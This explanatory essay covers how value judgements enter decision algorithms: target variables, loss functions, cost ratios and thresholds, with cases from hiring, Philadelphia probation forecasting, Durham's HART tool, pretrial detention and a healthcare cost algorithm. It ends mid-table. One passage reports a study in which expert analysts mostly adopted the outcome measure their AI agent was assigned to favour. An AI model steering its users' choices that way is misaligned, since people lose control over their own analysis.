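# Value judgements in decision algorithms, and whether optimal decisions can be legitimate

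## What is a decision algorithm, and where do people's choices enter it?

A decision algorithm is a procedure, usually learned from data, that decides or helps to decide how an institution treats a person. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts consult them on bail and sentencing. Some run without anyone looking at the individual case. Others give a score to a loan officer or a recruiter, who makes the final decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, treats the two arrangements as carrying similar risks, because people tend to follow a computer's advice and may lack the time or context to question it.

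Procedures learned from data work by optimisation, which means that a computer searches for the answer that makes some quantity, the objective function, as large or as small as possible. Before the search can start, someone has to decide what that quantity is, which facts about people count, and what follows from a high or low score. Many of these choices are value judgements, meaning judgements about what is good, fair or important rather than what is the case. Critics and defenders of decision algorithms disagree about how much of a decision's moral content these choices determine. They also disagree about whether an institution may impose a decision on someone because it came out best by the institution's own measure.

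### From a stack of applications to Nora's rejection

Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, describes Nora, a competent candidate whom a company rejects on the recommendation of a machine-learning algorithm. Nora wants to know why. The facts that counted against her would be part of the answer, but Kasirzadeh argues that the rest lies in how the company set up the problem.

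The company wants good employees, but a computer can't look up who is good. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that data mining can only estimate a quality that somebody has already defined, and that reasonable people will define "good" differently. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. Kasirzadeh adds that if replacing staff is expensive, the company may count as good anyone who is likely to stay a long time. Length of service then becomes the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The model now forecasts one of the company's costs rather than the quality of its staff, and someone who would do excellent work for ten months and then leave counts as a failure. Personnel records can show who stayed, but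 they can't establish whether staying makes an employee good.

Convenience also affects this choice. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target. The data scientists weighed a target's validity against its simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources it would need, and sometimes switched to another target when the first proved too hard to predict.

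Someone must next choose the features, the recorded facts about a person that the model takes as input. Kasirzadeh mentions the length of Nora's earlier jobs, her age and her education. Each feature has to be a number, so the model leaves out any quality that an institution thinks relevant but cannot quantify. A feature that predicts the target can also track race. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a firm whose software estimated which employees would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors, but dropped it because where people live in the United States is closely tied to race. Other companies kept using it. Statistics can measure how well distance predicts quitting and how closely it tracks race, but someone has to decide how much predictive value would justify a given correlation with race.

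The company must also gather past cases. Its records cover only people it hired and show only how they fared under the treatment they received. Suppose managers gave extra support to recruits who seemed likely to quit, and some stayed because of it. A model fitted to the raw records would rate similar applicants as unlikely to quit. Let Y be the outcome, X the features, and Y(0) the outcome a person would have without support. The company may want E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without support, but the raw records yield E[Y | X], the expected outcome given the mix of support that managers happened to provide.

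Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency and test whether language models account for it when writing prediction code. Without guidance, the five newest models they tested produced code aimed at the right quantity in 78% of responses about a job-training programme, 23% in child welfare and 2% in healthcare. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how interventions affect outcomes and what the predictions were for, the figure was above 99%. The newest models could therefore handle this problem once a person had described the purpose, but it is less clear whether people will keep defining the purpose themselves. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

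Training needs a loss function, an objective function that assigns a penalty to each kind of error and that the computer tries to minimise. Kasirzadeh's example is mean squared error:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here n is the number of past cases, yᵢ is 1 if person i left within a year and 0 if not, and f(xᵢ) is the model's estimate of the chance of leaving. An estimate of 0.7 gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for someone who leaves and 0.49 for someone who stays. Overstating the risk by a given amount gives the same loss as understating it by that amount, although overstating it may keep an applicant from getting a job and understating it may leave the firm needing a replacement. Nothing in the data requires that symmetry. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, observe that designers sometimes pick a loss simply because it is easy to compute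 with.

Fitting the model is the most mechanical stage. The computer adjusts the model's weights, step by step, in whatever direction lowers the total loss. Even here, the company has chosen the type of model and its settings, and Kasirzadeh asks on Nora's behalf why it did not use an algorithm more favourable to her.

An example with invented figures shows what the fitted model produces. Suppose the company scores 100 applicants, hires them all as an experiment and waits a year.

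| Predicted risk of leaving within a year | Applicants | Left | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50% (Nora's score) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate, meaning how common the predicted outcome is in the group, is 30%. The model is calibrated because the share of people who left matches the predicted risk in every row. For example, 10% of the people given a risk of 10% left. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since a model that gave all 100 people a risk of 30% would also be calibrated. That model would be less accurate, though, with a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the model in the table.

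The company still has to set a threshold, the score at which it starts to treat people differently. If it rejects everyone at 50% or above, it turns away 30 people, of whom 17 would have left. The other 13 are false positives, cases where the model predicted an event (here, leaving) that would not have happened. Of the 70 people it hires, 13 leave. These are false negatives, events the model failed to predict. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is (17 + 57)/100, or 74%. If the company raises the threshold to 70%, false positives fall to 3, false negatives rise to 23, and accuracy stays at 74%. Nora is rejected at the 50% threshold but hired at the 70% one, and the company can't use accuracy to choose between them.

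Doctors have had a formula for the best treatment threshold since 1975, but to use it, someone must supply the probabilities and say how good or bad each result would be for the patient. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that thresholds in practice have generally not been chosen using this formula.

Last, someone decides what action follows from the score. A 50% risk of leaving is a forecast, and rejection is only one possible response. The company could interview Nora, offer her better hours, or find out why half the people with her score quit. The same paper quotes a warning from a 2018 study of bail that "good predictors do not necessarily improve decisions."

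### What "optimal" means

Laufer and colleagues describe every optimisation by three components. The decision variable x lists what the decision-maker can choose. The objective function f(x) measures how good each choice is. The constraints rule some choices out. In standard form:

maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

Each g is a limit that the choice must not exceed, and each h is a condition that it must meet exactly. The choices that satisfy all of them form the feasible set, and the optimal choice is the one in that set with the highest f(x).

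Nora's case fits this form. The company chooses whom to hire, wants as many as possible to stay a year, and has 50 vacancies. The solution is to hire all 40 people with a score of 10% and any ten of those at 30%, for an expected 36 + 7 = 43 who stay. Given the scores, no other list of 50 has a higher expected number. "Optimal" means only that the list is best by a stated objective, among stated options, under stated constraints. With 90 vacancies, the optimal list includes Nora. If the objective were sales, the list might look quite different. Raising wages so that fewer people quit is not among the options, so the set-up treats turnover as a fact about the applicants rather than the job. Laufer and colleagues make the general point that defining the decision variable involves assumptions about who is in control and what they can change.

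Laufer and colleagues also explain why calling a decision "optimal" cannot justify it by itself. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" makes the worst hiring list the optimal one. More broadly, anyone can make any decision the optimal solution to some problem by narrowing the feasible set far enough and wording the objective suitably. They argue that being quantitative does not make optimisation ethically neutral, but they do not conclude that it is bound to go wrong.

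Where a value sits in the problem can matter as much as whether it is there. Laufer and colleagues take the case of a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower. Some made-up numbers show what happens. Say the tower has 100 flats, the minimum is 20, and monthly profit is 1,000 dollars on an ordinary flat and 400 on a rent-stabilised one. With s rent-stabilised flats the profit is

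1,000 × (100 − s) + 400 × s = 100,000 − 600s

Each additional rent-stabilised flat costs the developer 600 dollars, so the optimal number is exactly the required 20. A twenty-first would help a tenant as much as the twentieth did, but that benefit doesn't count in the optimisation, because a constraint rules out the choices that violate it without ranking the rest. Now suppose a housing association builds the same tower and wants to include as many rent-stabilised flats as it can while keeping profit at 70,000 dollars or more. It builds 50, which brings profit down to the minimum. Laufer and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a private transport company that maximises profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods and a public agency that maximises access subject to a budget.

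A developer has a reason to do only the minimum a constraint requires only when the value behind it conflicts with the objective. If rent-stabilised flats were the more profitable kind, the constraint would change nothing. Not every value should become an objective, either. A car company whose only objective was safety would build a car that never moved. Unlike an objective, a constraint cannot be traded away, so the developer must provide the twenty flats however much more profit it could make without them.

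### Three kinds of automation

Nora's employer could have automated its hiring in other ways, and the value judgements would then have entered at different points. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation.

An institution can write its existing rules into software. For example, an employer that requires a certain qualification can have a program reject every application without it. People made the rule, and others can read and dispute it, though programmers may mistranslate it or decide for themselves what its ambiguous parts mean. Such software also cannot take account of facts that nobody anticipated. In a system the chapter describes for allocating state-funded carers, one field was for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee.

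A second approach uses machine learning to imitate past human judgements. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s used its earlier admission files to develop a program that helped sort applications. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had before it. In this approach, the value judgements come from the earlier decision-makers, including any they would not have wanted to write down.

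Nora's case belongs to the remaining kind, predictive optimisation, in which an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and uses the prediction to make a decision about them. The weight of each feature depends on how much it helps to predict the target, so any argument is mostly about the target rather than how much experience or education should count. According to the chapter, an explicit target can make an institution's aims clearer than a negotiated list of criteria does, and people can measure how well the rule predicts it, but it is harder to fit several aims, such as merit and need, into a single target. Prediction can also be hard to distinguish from imitation. If the company had chosen supervisors' ratings as its target instead of length of service, its model would have been forecasting human opinions.

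All three kinds can be biased, in the sense of treating some groups worse than others, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* first considers whether an institution may rightly decide this way at all. Even if a model had the same error rates for men and women, and for every ethnic group, a company might still have no right to refuse Nora a job because people who resemble her on paper tended to leave.

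## How does a loss function rank one person's harm against another's?

To choose a threshold, Nora's employer would have to decide how much worse it is to hire someone who leaves than to turn away someone who would have stayed. In policing and the courts, the two errors usually harm different people. If an official wrongly treats a dangerous person as safe, somebody else may become a victim, whereas a safe person wrongly treated as dangerous bears the consequences personally. A loss function for these decisions therefore sets how much weight one person's harm gets relative to another's.

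### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose an official must decide whether to flag someone, meaning to treat them as high risk. Let p be the probability that the person will commit a serious offence, c_FN the cost of a false negative and c_FP the cost of a false positive. Leaving the person unflagged is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging them is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

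p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (c_FN + c_FP) > c_FP, and so

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false negative is r times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). Equal costs give 50%, a ratio of 10:1 gives 1/11 or 9.1%, and a ratio of 20:1 gives 1/21 or 4.8%. Nora's predicted risk was exactly 50%, so neither decision in her case was more likely to be correct than the other.

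Some invented figures show how much the ratio matters. Suppose a calibrated model gives 700 people a 1% risk of committing a serious offence, 200 people a 6% risk, 75 people a 20% risk and 25 people a 64% risk. Of these 1,000 people, 50 go on to commit a serious offence.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | People flagged | Offenders among them | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
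| 1:1 | 50% | 25 | 16 | 9 | 34 | 95.7% |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 100 | 31 | 69 | 19 | 91.2% |
| 20:1 | 4.8% | 300 | 43 | 257 | 7 | 73.6% |

The model and the people are the same in every row, yet the number flagged rises from 25 to 300. Accuracy is necessarily highest at 1:1, because maximising accuracy means minimising the total number of errors, with each counted equally. So a team that picks its decision rule by accuracy, or uses a loss that doesn't weight the two kinds of error, has still judged that missing a future offender is exactly as bad as flagging a harmless person.

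Software makes it easy to give this answer by accident. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, gives both outcomes a weight of 1 unless the user changes it. Its "balanced" setting instead weights each outcome in inverse proportion to how often it occurs. For the 1,000 people above, that setting would make a missed offender count 19 times as much as a mistaken flag, and in a population where 1% offend, 99 times as much. How rare an offence is doesn't determine how bad it is, although the setting's name suggests neutrality. A team can also report p alone and leave the threshold to officials, who then have to choose the ratio themselves.

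Losses rank harms in the same way when the prediction is a quantity. Imagine five people who look identical on paper. Four need no home care and one needs 100 hours, so the recorded outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the model must give all five the same number, m. Under squared error the total loss is

4m² + (100 − m)²

which is smallest at m = 20, the mean. Under absolute error, which charges each mistake in proportion to its size, the total is

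4m + (100 − m) = 100 + 3m

which is smallest at m = 0, the median. An agency that trained its model with absolute error would plan no care for anyone. Each extra hour in the plan moves it an hour further from the truth for four people and an hour closer for one, so the four prevail. Squared error charges far more for one large mistake than for several small ones, and this pulls the plan towards the person in need. If the agency instead counted each missing hour as ten times as bad as each surplus hour, the total would be 4m + 10(100 − m), and the best plan would be 100 hours for everybody. All three plans are optimal for the same five people.

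When the outcome is yes or no, recorded as 1 or 0, the mean is the share of people who have the outcome, which is a probability. The median is whichever outcome is more common, so minimising absolute error again gives the 50% threshold.

### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In the 2000s, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people. An officer in one of its ordinary units typically handled 150 to 200 of them, most of whom did little more than report once a month. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast which people under supervision would commit murder, so it could concentrate its resources on them. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe the model they built, which predicted whether a person would be charged with homicide or attempted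 homicide within two years of starting supervision.

Such charges are rare, appearing in 322 (1.1%) of the 30,000 cases used for training. A model that forecast no murders would have been right about 99% of the time but useless to the department, so the researchers had to ask officials how bad each kind of error would be. The officials thought it would be very bad to miss a future murderer. A false positive troubled them much less, because the main loss would be the expense of extra services, which might help the person anyway. When pressed for a figure, they broadly agreed that missing a murderer was ten times as bad as a false positive.

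That figure came from administrators, who thought of a false positive largely as a cost to their own department. Berk and colleagues also point out that homicides affect how the media and the public judge the department, so its officials had their own reasons to fear a false negative. A probationer asked for the same figure might have thought first about closer surveillance.

The model was a random forest, which grows hundreds of decision trees, each from a different random sample of past cases, and combines their votes. The researchers built in the cost ratio by adjusting the mix of homicide and other cases in each sample through trial and error. They considered the ratio met when the forecasts contained roughly ten false positives for every false negative. Ratios between 7:1 and 12:1 gave similar enough results that the officials raised no misgivings.

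The researchers then tested the model on 33,190 cases they had held back. It flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 faced a homicide charge within two years and 2,193 did not. It missed another 198 people who were charged. The model therefore identified 43% of those charged, and 6.3% of the people it flagged were true positives, against a base rate of 1.0%. Berk and colleagues describe this as an eightfold improvement, but the test counts give about sixfold. On the training data, logistic regression, an older statistical method, flagged only two people, one of them correctly.

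In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, a published comment on the model, Seed (2009) called that comparison unfair. The logistic regression had flagged only people with a predicted risk above 50%, which is the right threshold when both kinds of error are weighted equally. At a 10:1 weighting, the threshold should have been 9.1%, and logistic regression can apply it as easily as any other method that produces probabilities.

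Seed also argued that Berk and colleagues had mistaken a ratio of error counts for a ratio of harms. The training results contained 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, about 9.5 to one, which Berk and colleagues treated as very close to the officials' target. But the officials had said how much worse one error is than the other, which doesn't determine how many of each there should be.

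The example of 1,000 invented people shows how the cost ratio differs from the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If an agency already flags the 25 people at 64%, also flagging the 75 at 20% catches 15 more offenders and adds 60 false positives, or four for each offender caught. That is worthwhile if missing an offender is ten times as bad as flagging someone by mistake. Flagging the 200 people at 6% as well catches another 12 offenders and adds 188 false positives, almost 16 for each offender, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 20:1 but not at 10:1. The cost ratio determines how many extra false positives are acceptable for catching one more offender. The total numbers of errors also depend on how common the offence is and how well the model tells people apart. With the right threshold for 10:1, the example has fewer than four false positives for each false negative, and with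 the right threshold for 20:1 it has 37. An agency could adopt a ratio of counts as a goal in itself, but a model that made twice as many errors of both kinds would meet that goal just as well.

Seed judged the model by the officials' own ratio, measuring harm in units of one false positive. In the test, the model's errors came to 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 people who faced a charge, for a total of 3,450. (Seed gives 3,480, having taken the number as 348.) If a missed homicide was ten times as bad as a mistaken flag, the department would have done less harm by ignoring the forecasts. Using the model does less harm than flagging nobody only if a missed homicide is more than about 15 times as bad as a mistaken flag.

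Seed suggested that ten to one might be too low, and was not proposing that the department flag nobody. The sums show that the model flagged too many people for a ratio of 10:1, not that it was worthless. A smaller group with the highest scores might well have had a risk above 9.1%. The average risk in the flagged group was 6.3%, and the people at its edge presumably had a lower risk than that. At the margin, the officials were therefore accepting at least fifteen false positives to avoid one missed homicide, rather than the ten they had agreed to.

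### What a false positive does to someone

A false positive from the Philadelphia model meant that someone received more supervision and services than they needed. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* describes it this way. Seed mistakenly took it to mean holding someone in prison without need. Berk and colleagues write that the model's purpose was not to decide who should stay free. The department sent the people it flagged to a special unit where each officer had fewer than 20 cases and could offer cognitive behavioural therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills.

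The correction matters because the ten-to-one ratio was a judgement about supervision. Suppose, for illustration, that needless imprisonment is 20 times as bad as needless supervision. If a false positive under supervision has a loss of 1 and a missed homicide has a loss of 10, then a false positive in prison has a loss of 20, and the threshold rises from 9.1% to 20/(20 + 10), or 67%. At that threshold the official would flag none of the 1,000 people in the example. Yet Philadelphia judges had asked for the same forecasts to help them decide on bail, when about 6,000 people were awaiting trial in custody and another 30,000 at liberty. The probabilities might have carried over to that decision with some checking, but the ten-to-one ratio could not.

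Supervision can also do harm. Berk and colleagues mention that people can go to prison for breaking the conditions of their release, for example by missing an appointment, and having more appointments gives a person more chances to miss one.

The simple formula also assumes that flagging a dangerous person prevents the harm. Berk and colleagues call this an open question for the special unit, and report that some people committed new crimes before it could help them. If the unit prevents only a share e of the offences, flagging a dangerous person avoids an expected loss of e × c_FN rather than c_FN, and the threshold becomes c_FP / (c_FP + e × c_FN). With a 10:1 ratio and a unit that prevents one homicide in five, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A weak intervention calls for a much higher threshold, even if the harms are weighted the same way.

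Berk and colleagues reasonably defend such numbers by pointing out that judges and parole boards also weigh the two errors, but without measuring either. Since nobody blames them for detaining someone who would not have killed, they have an incentive to lock up too many people. Others can at least dispute an explicit ratio, and Seed used it to check the arithmetic.

The ratio can also differ between projects. *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009) describes another model for people on probation or parole, in which one false negative counted as much as about 20 false positives. That model forecast who would become a victim of homicide or attempted homicide, as well as who would commit one. The broader target may justify a different ratio, but moving from 10:1 to 20:1 nearly halves the risk at which an agency should flag someone.

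### Durham's three levels of risk

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, worked with Cambridge statisticians to introduce the same kind of model in its custody suites. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only less serious offences (moderate) or none (low). Serious offences included murder, wounding, robbery and sexual offences. Custody officers kept the final decision. According to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, an out-of-court programme that aimed to prevent reoffending.

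The developers built HART from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 predictors, most of them about the suspect's criminal history. With three forecasts and three possible outcomes, there are six kinds of error, and the force decided how to weigh them. It considered the worst error to be a low-risk forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence.

In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, Urwin (2016) tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013. The table compares the results with the developers' estimates.

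| | When built | In validation |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Suspects who proved high risk: forecast high | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Suspects who proved high risk: forecast moderate | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| Suspects who proved high risk: forecast low | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| Suspects forecast high who proved high risk | 48.5% | 33.8% |

Models usually do worse on new data, and Urwin notes that recorded violent and sexual offences in Durham were rising at the time. She emphasises that the worst error remained rare, since about 2% of the suspects whom HART forecast as low risk went on to commit a serious offence. This is a success by the force's own ranking of errors. Someone who ranked them differently could point out that the share of future serious offenders whom HART rated as moderate risk, and so as possible candidates for Checkpoint, was twice what the developers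 had expected. Or they could point out that HART forecast high risk in 332 cases where the suspect had no new offence, compared with 108 cases of the worst error.

Urwin's "cost ratios" show the same confusion that Seed found in the Philadelphia work. They are ratios of error counts, such as the number of suspects forecast as high risk who had no new offence, divided by the number forecast as low risk who committed a serious one. That ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.1 between building the model and validating it because the population changed, although the force's view of how bad each error was had stayed the same.

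Urwin also examined three cases of the worst error. In two, the police took no further action after the later arrest, and in the third a court acquitted the suspect. These cases may well have involved real victims, but the model's developers gave an arrest without a conviction the same weight as a proven attack.

Oswald and colleagues propose a checklist for police forces that want to use such tools. It includes a recommendation that a force that leans towards avoiding false negatives should consider how it justifies this. The campaign group Fair Trials reports that Durham used HART on more than 12,000 people and stopped in 2021. The force cited the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements.

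### Would the public choose the same ratios?

Officials set the ratios in Philadelphia and Durham, although the harms fell mostly on other people. In a survey experiment, researchers asked 575 Americans to choose a cost ratio for a risk assessment, and randomly varied the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process. Respondents were willing to accept more false positives than false negatives, but to a lesser extent than existing tools do. Their answers shifted with the seriousness of the offence, which fits the view that no single ratio suits every decision. The researchers suggest that public opinion could help to set the ratio, though this also raises questions about who should choose.

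People seem to weigh the errors differently when the subject is guilt rather than risk. Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) ran three experiments with 2,492 people on "proxy crimes", laws that punish conduct because it tends to accompany another offence. Support for such laws depended mainly on how many innocent people they would catch, and much less on how many guilty people they would miss. This is closer to the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which treats the false positive as the worse error. A police force that weights false negatives ten times as heavily as false positives reverses the maxim. That may be defensible when the consequence is a place on a support programme, but it is much harder to defend when the consequence is detention.

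In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the harms of detention and crime on one scale. US constitutional law lets courts detain people before trial when the public's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but it provides no method for comparing the two. Stevenson and Mayson asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a particular crime, and which of the two they would choose. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers differed little by race, gender or class, or by whether respondents had been in jail or been victims of crime.

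The threshold formula counts no cost for detaining a person who would have offended. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, it would therefore allow a month's detention for anyone with a risk above 50%. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the law does not permit this omission. Someone awaiting trial is presumed innocent and may not yet be punished, so their suffering has to count in full whether or not they would have offended. A court should therefore detain someone only when p × c_crime is greater than c_detention, and with equal harms no probability is high enough. On one widely used risk tool, 2.5% of the people in the highest risk group are rearrested for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, according to The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, 200 month-long detentions would avert five violent crimes and do 40 times as much harm as they prevented.

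Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts tacitly count a detainee's welfare for less than a potential victim's. They take seriously the argument that this is justified because people under arrest may be partly to blame for the risk they pose, but they find it hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Their calculation leaves out indirect harms, such as fear in a neighbourhood and the expense of running jails, because crime and detention both cause indirect harms. Many people reject the whole exercise because they think the state may never lock up a responsible adult for something that person has not yet done.

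It is unclear how much weight to give survey answers, partly because they may depend on wording. Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents to imagine the harm happening to themselves, and in an episode of the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7), Stevenson contrasts this with asking about a third person. Someone thinking about a stranger in jail might give a much lower figure. In six experiments with 3,484 US adults, people were also more willing to accept mistakes as a consequence of a policy before any had occurred than afterwards. In the survey of 575 Americans, respondents' numeracy influenced the ratios they chose, which is unsurprising, since even professional researchers have confused a ratio of costs with a ratio of counts.

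These objections make it difficult to derive a precise public ratio from a survey, and precision matters because the threshold is 25% at 3:1 and 9.1% at 10:1. They weaken the finding about detention much less. Even if the median respondent exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, detaining the highest risk group for a month would still do four times as much harm as it prevented. The same objections apply to the 10:1 ratio that officials in Philadelphia gave in conversation when pressed.

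### Costs that vary with the person

A single ratio treats every false negative as equally bad, and every false positive too. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, drop that assumption. They let the costs depend on a person's features, x, so the threshold does too:

c(x) = c_FP(x) / (c_FP(x) + c_FN(x))

In this formula, the cost of an error is the loss from the wrong decision minus the loss from the right one, so it can include the harm that detention does to people who would have offended. A bank could let this cost grow with the size of the loan, and a court could let it depend on the alleged crime and the length of detention.

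Directly finding the best decision rule for such losses is computationally very hard. Babii and colleagues prove that a simpler method works: the analyst weights each past case using the losses from getting it right or wrong, then trains an ordinary logistic regression or neural network on the weighted cases. The policymaker has to supply the losses, because the data don't contain them.

The researchers tried this on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, taking their costs from an earlier cost-benefit analysis of pretrial detention. To express concern for racial justice, they doubled most costs and benefits for Black defendants. With logistic regression, the weighting cut the total cost on the test cases from 6,680 to 5,909. False negatives fell from 577 to 549, but false positives, people whom the model would have detained needlessly, rose from 105 to 143.

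Babii and colleagues compare a model without any weights to one with both the cost estimates and the racial weights, so their figures don't show which of the two caused the rise. But such weights may fail to protect the group they are meant for, because the formula sets the threshold by the ratio between the two error costs. If both costs double for a group, its threshold stays the same. To make wrongful detention rarer among Black defendants, a policymaker would have to raise the cost of a false positive for them by a larger factor than the cost of a false negative.

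A loss function that weighs harm differently for each person can also favour people who are already well off. Suppose it assigns a loss of 10 to a missed offence, 1 to needlessly detaining a defendant without work, and 2 to needlessly detaining one who would lose a good salary. To minimise expected loss, the court detains the first defendant if their risk of offending is above 9.1%, and the second if it is above 16.7%. If both have a 12% risk, the court detains the unemployed defendant and releases the other. Using the same losses for both would treat them alike, but it would assume that a month in jail does the same harm to someone who would lose a job or a home as to someone who would lose neither.

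## What is the algorithm told to predict, and is that the right question?

A loss function sets how much each error counts, but an error here is only a mismatch between the model's output and a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor measure of what an institution cares about, the institution can use a model that makes few errors and still help or punish the wrong people.

### How a purpose becomes a target variable

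Nobody can look up Nora's merit as an employee, how well a teacher teaches or how much care a patient needs. Social scientists call such things constructs, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adopt the term in *Measurement and Fairness*. Turning a construct into something measurable is called operationalising it, and this always involves assumptions. For example, researchers who use income to measure socioeconomic status will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement, and that computer scientists often miss this because they treat the two as the same.

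One warning sign is a measurement that varies widely when the construct should be steady. Some American school districts score teachers using changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach mention Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the right thing, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree.

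Practical obstacles can change the target while a project is under way. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a project at a company they call CarCorp. Their account is based on six months that one of them spent working in the parent company's data science team. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

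The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer could finance, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers had told CarCorp whom they approved, and the data scientists said they could not do the matching without that information. CarCorp did have approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above 500. The task then became sorting people into those above and below 500. Many records gave only a range of 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of 500, and the best models did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

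The two versions of the task would have treated people differently. Matching would have given most people a chance of reaching some dealer, but it would also have reproduced any bias in the dealers' past choices. Under the 500 rule, people with lower scores might never have reached a dealer, though dealers might also have considered some people unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. The staff chose between them based on the data they had, what more data would cost, and what a model might be able to predict, without debating which was fairer. This is a single case, but Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in the firm's other projects, and Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with data scientists suggest the same.

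### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, and to data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get.

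The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

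The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Someone who checked only whether the model was calibrated for cost would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores.

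The gap arose because patients generate costs only when they receive care. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs correctly had to give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, so making it more accurate would not have helped.

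Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
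| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

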